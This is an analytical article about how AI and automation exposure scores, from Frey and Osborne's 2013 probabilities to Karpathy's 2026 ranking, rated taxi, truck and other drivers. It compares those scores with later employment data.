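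One surviving copy of the ranking, on the website Indexator, lists occupations from most to least exposed. It omits the scores, but the alphabetical order restarts each time the score drops by one. Counting the groups gives taxi drivers and heavy truck drivers a 5, bus drivers a 4 and delivery drivers a 3. The same method reproduces the scores Ma reports for other jobs. The list combines taxi drivers with shuttle drivers and chauffeurs, and places 165 occupations above them and 134 below.

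Other indexes measure what people use AI for now. According to Apollo's *Impact of AI on U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Anthropic derives its index from records of conversations with Claude. Tools for Humans' *will AI replace chauffeurs?* lists a score of 0.0% for chauffeurs on that index, which is unsurprising because people can't use Claude to drive.

| Score | What it asks | Drivers' place |
|---|---|---|
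| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Could computer-controlled equipment do every task? | Taxi drivers 89%, above 75% of occupations |
| International Labour Organization, 2025 | How much of the work could generative AI do? | Car, taxi and van drivers 0.28 out of 1, above 51% |
| Karpathy, March 2026 | How much will AI, mainly digital AI, reshape the job? | Taxi drivers 5 out of 10, above 39% |
| Anthropic's index | How much do people use Claude for these tasks? | Chauffeurs 0.0% |

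Taxi drivers fell from the top quarter to the middle when scores were based on researchers' or models' ratings of what AI could do, and to the bottom when scores were based on what people do with a chatbot. Apollo's chart comparing several studies' estimates appears to place heavy truck drivers beside janitors and dancers at the low end.

### Why drivers' scores fell while robotaxis spread

The most striking AI technology was the self-driving car in 2013 and the chatbot by 2023. Each time, researchers scored jobs against the technology that had just surprised them. The newer scores correctly reflect that language models threaten little of a driver's work, but most of them leave out the software that drives a Waymo, which is also AI.

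Earlier work by the economist Michael Webb had shown how to avoid this confusion. He matched the wording of patents with descriptions of job tasks to give each occupation separate scores for robots, software and AI, so an occupation can score high on one and low on another. A worker's risk depends mostly on the highest score, because one technology that can do the job is enough to replace them. If taxi drivers scored 0 for chatbots and 9 for self-driving cars, the average of 4.5 would understate their risk.

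Two commercial websites show how much a score depends on which technologies it counts. 99helpers' *Is Taxi Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs Safe From AI?* counts autonomous vehicles and rates the drivers' risk at 7 out of 10. Collab365 gives taxi drivers 13 out of 100 and rates driving passengers as their most durable task. Neither is a serious source on the labor market, but a worried driver is more likely to find these pages than the studies behind them. Tools for Humans describes self-driving technology as confined to labs and limited deployments, which was out of date well before 2026.

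Karpathy's instructions would suggest a score below 5 for a job that is almost entirely physical, but Gemini probably raised the score because it had learned about robotaxis. *Which Jobs are at Risk From AI*, from the Indian think tank CSEP, finds that Karpathy's ranking broadly agrees with published studies, but notes that language models asked for such ratings often repeat popular narratives. The agreement is weak evidence for the ranking, since Gemini had presumably learned from the same studies and the news coverage of them.

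### Tests against later employment

In a 2022 study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel collected 27 occupations used as examples of jobs at risk in well-known writing on automation. He separated those that only robots and recent AI could plausibly affect from those that older computing had already changed.

Employment in the first group, which included heavy truck drivers, fast food workers, janitors and translators, grew by 13.9% between 2008 and 2018, while all US jobs grew by 6.6%. The number of heavy truck drivers grew by 8.9%. In the second group, the number of telemarketers halved and the number of computer programmers fell by 41%. The bureau's researchers attributed the telemarketing losses mostly to do-not-call lists and caller ID, and the programming losses mostly to work moving abroad.

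Handel's job counts also allow a rough test of the 2013 scores. Of the 26 occupations with figures for both years, Frey and Osborne had scored 14 above 70%. Total employment grew about 9% in those 14 and about 6% in the other 12. The scores were not a useful guide, at least for the jobs people were most worried about.

The test is not entirely fair to Frey and Osborne. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and allowed perhaps a decade or two. Handel's data stop five years after they published, and he compares past job losses with a 47% fall in employment that they never forecast. But they also called the probabilities a rough timeline in which high-scoring occupations would be automated first, and there was no sign of this by 2018.

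The OECD found more support for scores of this kind. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez reported in 2021 that across 21 countries, employment since 2012 had grown by 6% in occupations at high risk of automation and by 18% in those at low risk. Their risk scores came from a task-based method like the one Arntz and her colleagues used. In a separate OECD paper that year, Georgieff and Raphaela Hyee found no clear overall relationship between exposure to AI and employment growth.

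In 2025, Morgan Frank, Yong-Yeol Ahn and Esteban Moro tested several exposure scores against US unemployment insurance records from 2010 to 2020. No single score predicted which occupations would have more unemployment, but a combination predicted it fairly well. One would expect this if each score captures a different technology. A combination can also fit past data by luck, so how well it predicts unemployment after 2020 would be better evidence.

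Language-model scores have had a more recent success. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in payroll records that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. Yet Ma cites an analysis by the trading firm Citadel Securities showing that job postings for software engineers, who score 9 on Karpathy's scale, were up 11% in early 2026 from a year before.

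These newer checks are of little use for studying taxi drivers, because payroll records leave out contract drivers and most of them cannot claim ordinary unemployment insurance. Heavy truck drivers are easier to count, and they held 24% more jobs in 2024 than in 2008.

### Five occupations under an old score and a new one

The table ranks five occupations by their 2013 probability and by Karpathy's 2026 score, with 1 for the most at risk. The last column uses Handel's counts for 2008 to 2018, except for taxi drivers, who are not in his tables. Their figure is the growth in self-employed taxi and ride-hailing businesses in Census Bureau data from 2013 to 2019.

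| Occupation | 2013 probability | 2013 rank | 2026 score | 2026 rank | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drivers | 89% | 1 | 5 | 3 (tie) | more than sixfold growth |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% | 2 | 5 | 3 (tie) | +8.9% |
| Janitors | 66% | 3 | 1 | 5 | +1.2% |
| Computer programmers | 48% | 4 | 9 | 1 (tie) | −41.3% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 5 | 9 | 1 (tie) | +49.4% |

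Among the five occupations compared, the one that the 2013 score put most at risk grew the most, while programmers, ranked fourth, lost more than two in five of their jobs. The rank correlation between the 2013 ranking and the ranking by actual losses is −0.4, on a scale from +1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones. Five occupations are too few to prove anything, and a different five could easily have given a positive result.

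The last column can't test the 2026 score, because it ends before language models were good enough to affect any of these jobs. Programmers had already lost jobs, largely to workers abroad, and translators were still gaining them in 2018 because cross-border trade was growing. Even skeptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor accept that many translators have lost work since then. If both occupations shrink in the next few years, the new score will look accurate for these five, though it will still have missed the effect of robotaxis on drivers.

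In 2013 Frey and Osborne judged that computers could learn to drive taxis, and in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas they were right. But for the rest of that decade, ride-hailing and navigation apps brought in drivers instead of replacing them.

### What a score leaves out

A machine that can do a job may still cost more than the worker. Frey and Osborne said they had not accounted for wages or the price of equipment, and gave the example of cotton spinning, which was first mechanized in 18th-century Britain because wages there were high compared with the price of machinery. Robotaxis likewise compete with drivers' pay, which differs greatly between Wuhan and San Francisco, but a score for technical ability, however accurate, would be the same in both cities.

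Scores also omit demand. If workers' output per hour rises by a fraction *p* and demand for what they produce rises by a fraction *d*, the number of jobs changes by a factor of

(1 + *d*) / (1 + *p*)

If AI doubles a programmer's output (*p* = 1), demand for software must also double to keep the number of programmers the same. If demand grows by only 50%, a quarter of the jobs disappear. An exposure score is at best an estimate of *p* and doesn't measure growth in demand. Karpathy warned that a score of 9 for software developers didn't mean there would be fewer of them.

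OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* sorts jobs into four groups to try to account for demand. It puts 18% of jobs at higher risk of automation in the short term and 24% in a group that may shrink, though people will still be needed for key tasks. It says 12% could grow because AI makes the work cheaper, and 46% should change less. OpenAI says these are not forecasts of job losses either. The company has a commercial interest in how people see its products' effect on jobs.

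The speed of displacement is the hardest thing to predict from a score. *Mapping AI's Labor Impact* finds that companies have adopted AI more slowly than the technology allows in some areas, and before the technology was ready in others. The 2013 paper gave taxi drivers an 89% probability of automation, but its only timeframe was "perhaps a decade or two". Thirteen years later, about 1% of American ride-hailing trips have no driver. The two decades aren't over, so the estimate isn't yet wrong, but a driver in 2013 could not have used it to decide whether to take out a five-year car loan.

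Forecasts of displacement can affect employment before the machines arrive, as Salman concluded about truck drivers. Households in the most exposed areas also changed their spending on alcohol and tobacco in ways consistent with greater anxiety about automation. A widely believed high score might therefore reduce the number of drivers for a while even if the technology fails.

Finally, a national score can't reflect differences in local law. Frey and Osborne noted that California and Nevada were changing their rules for driverless cars while other states had yet to start, and that doctors' resistance had helped end a £12.7 billion project for electronic patient records in Britain. They declined to predict how such disputes would go. Taxi drivers in Boston and San Francisco still have the same score in 2026, although only those in San Francisco compete with robotaxis.
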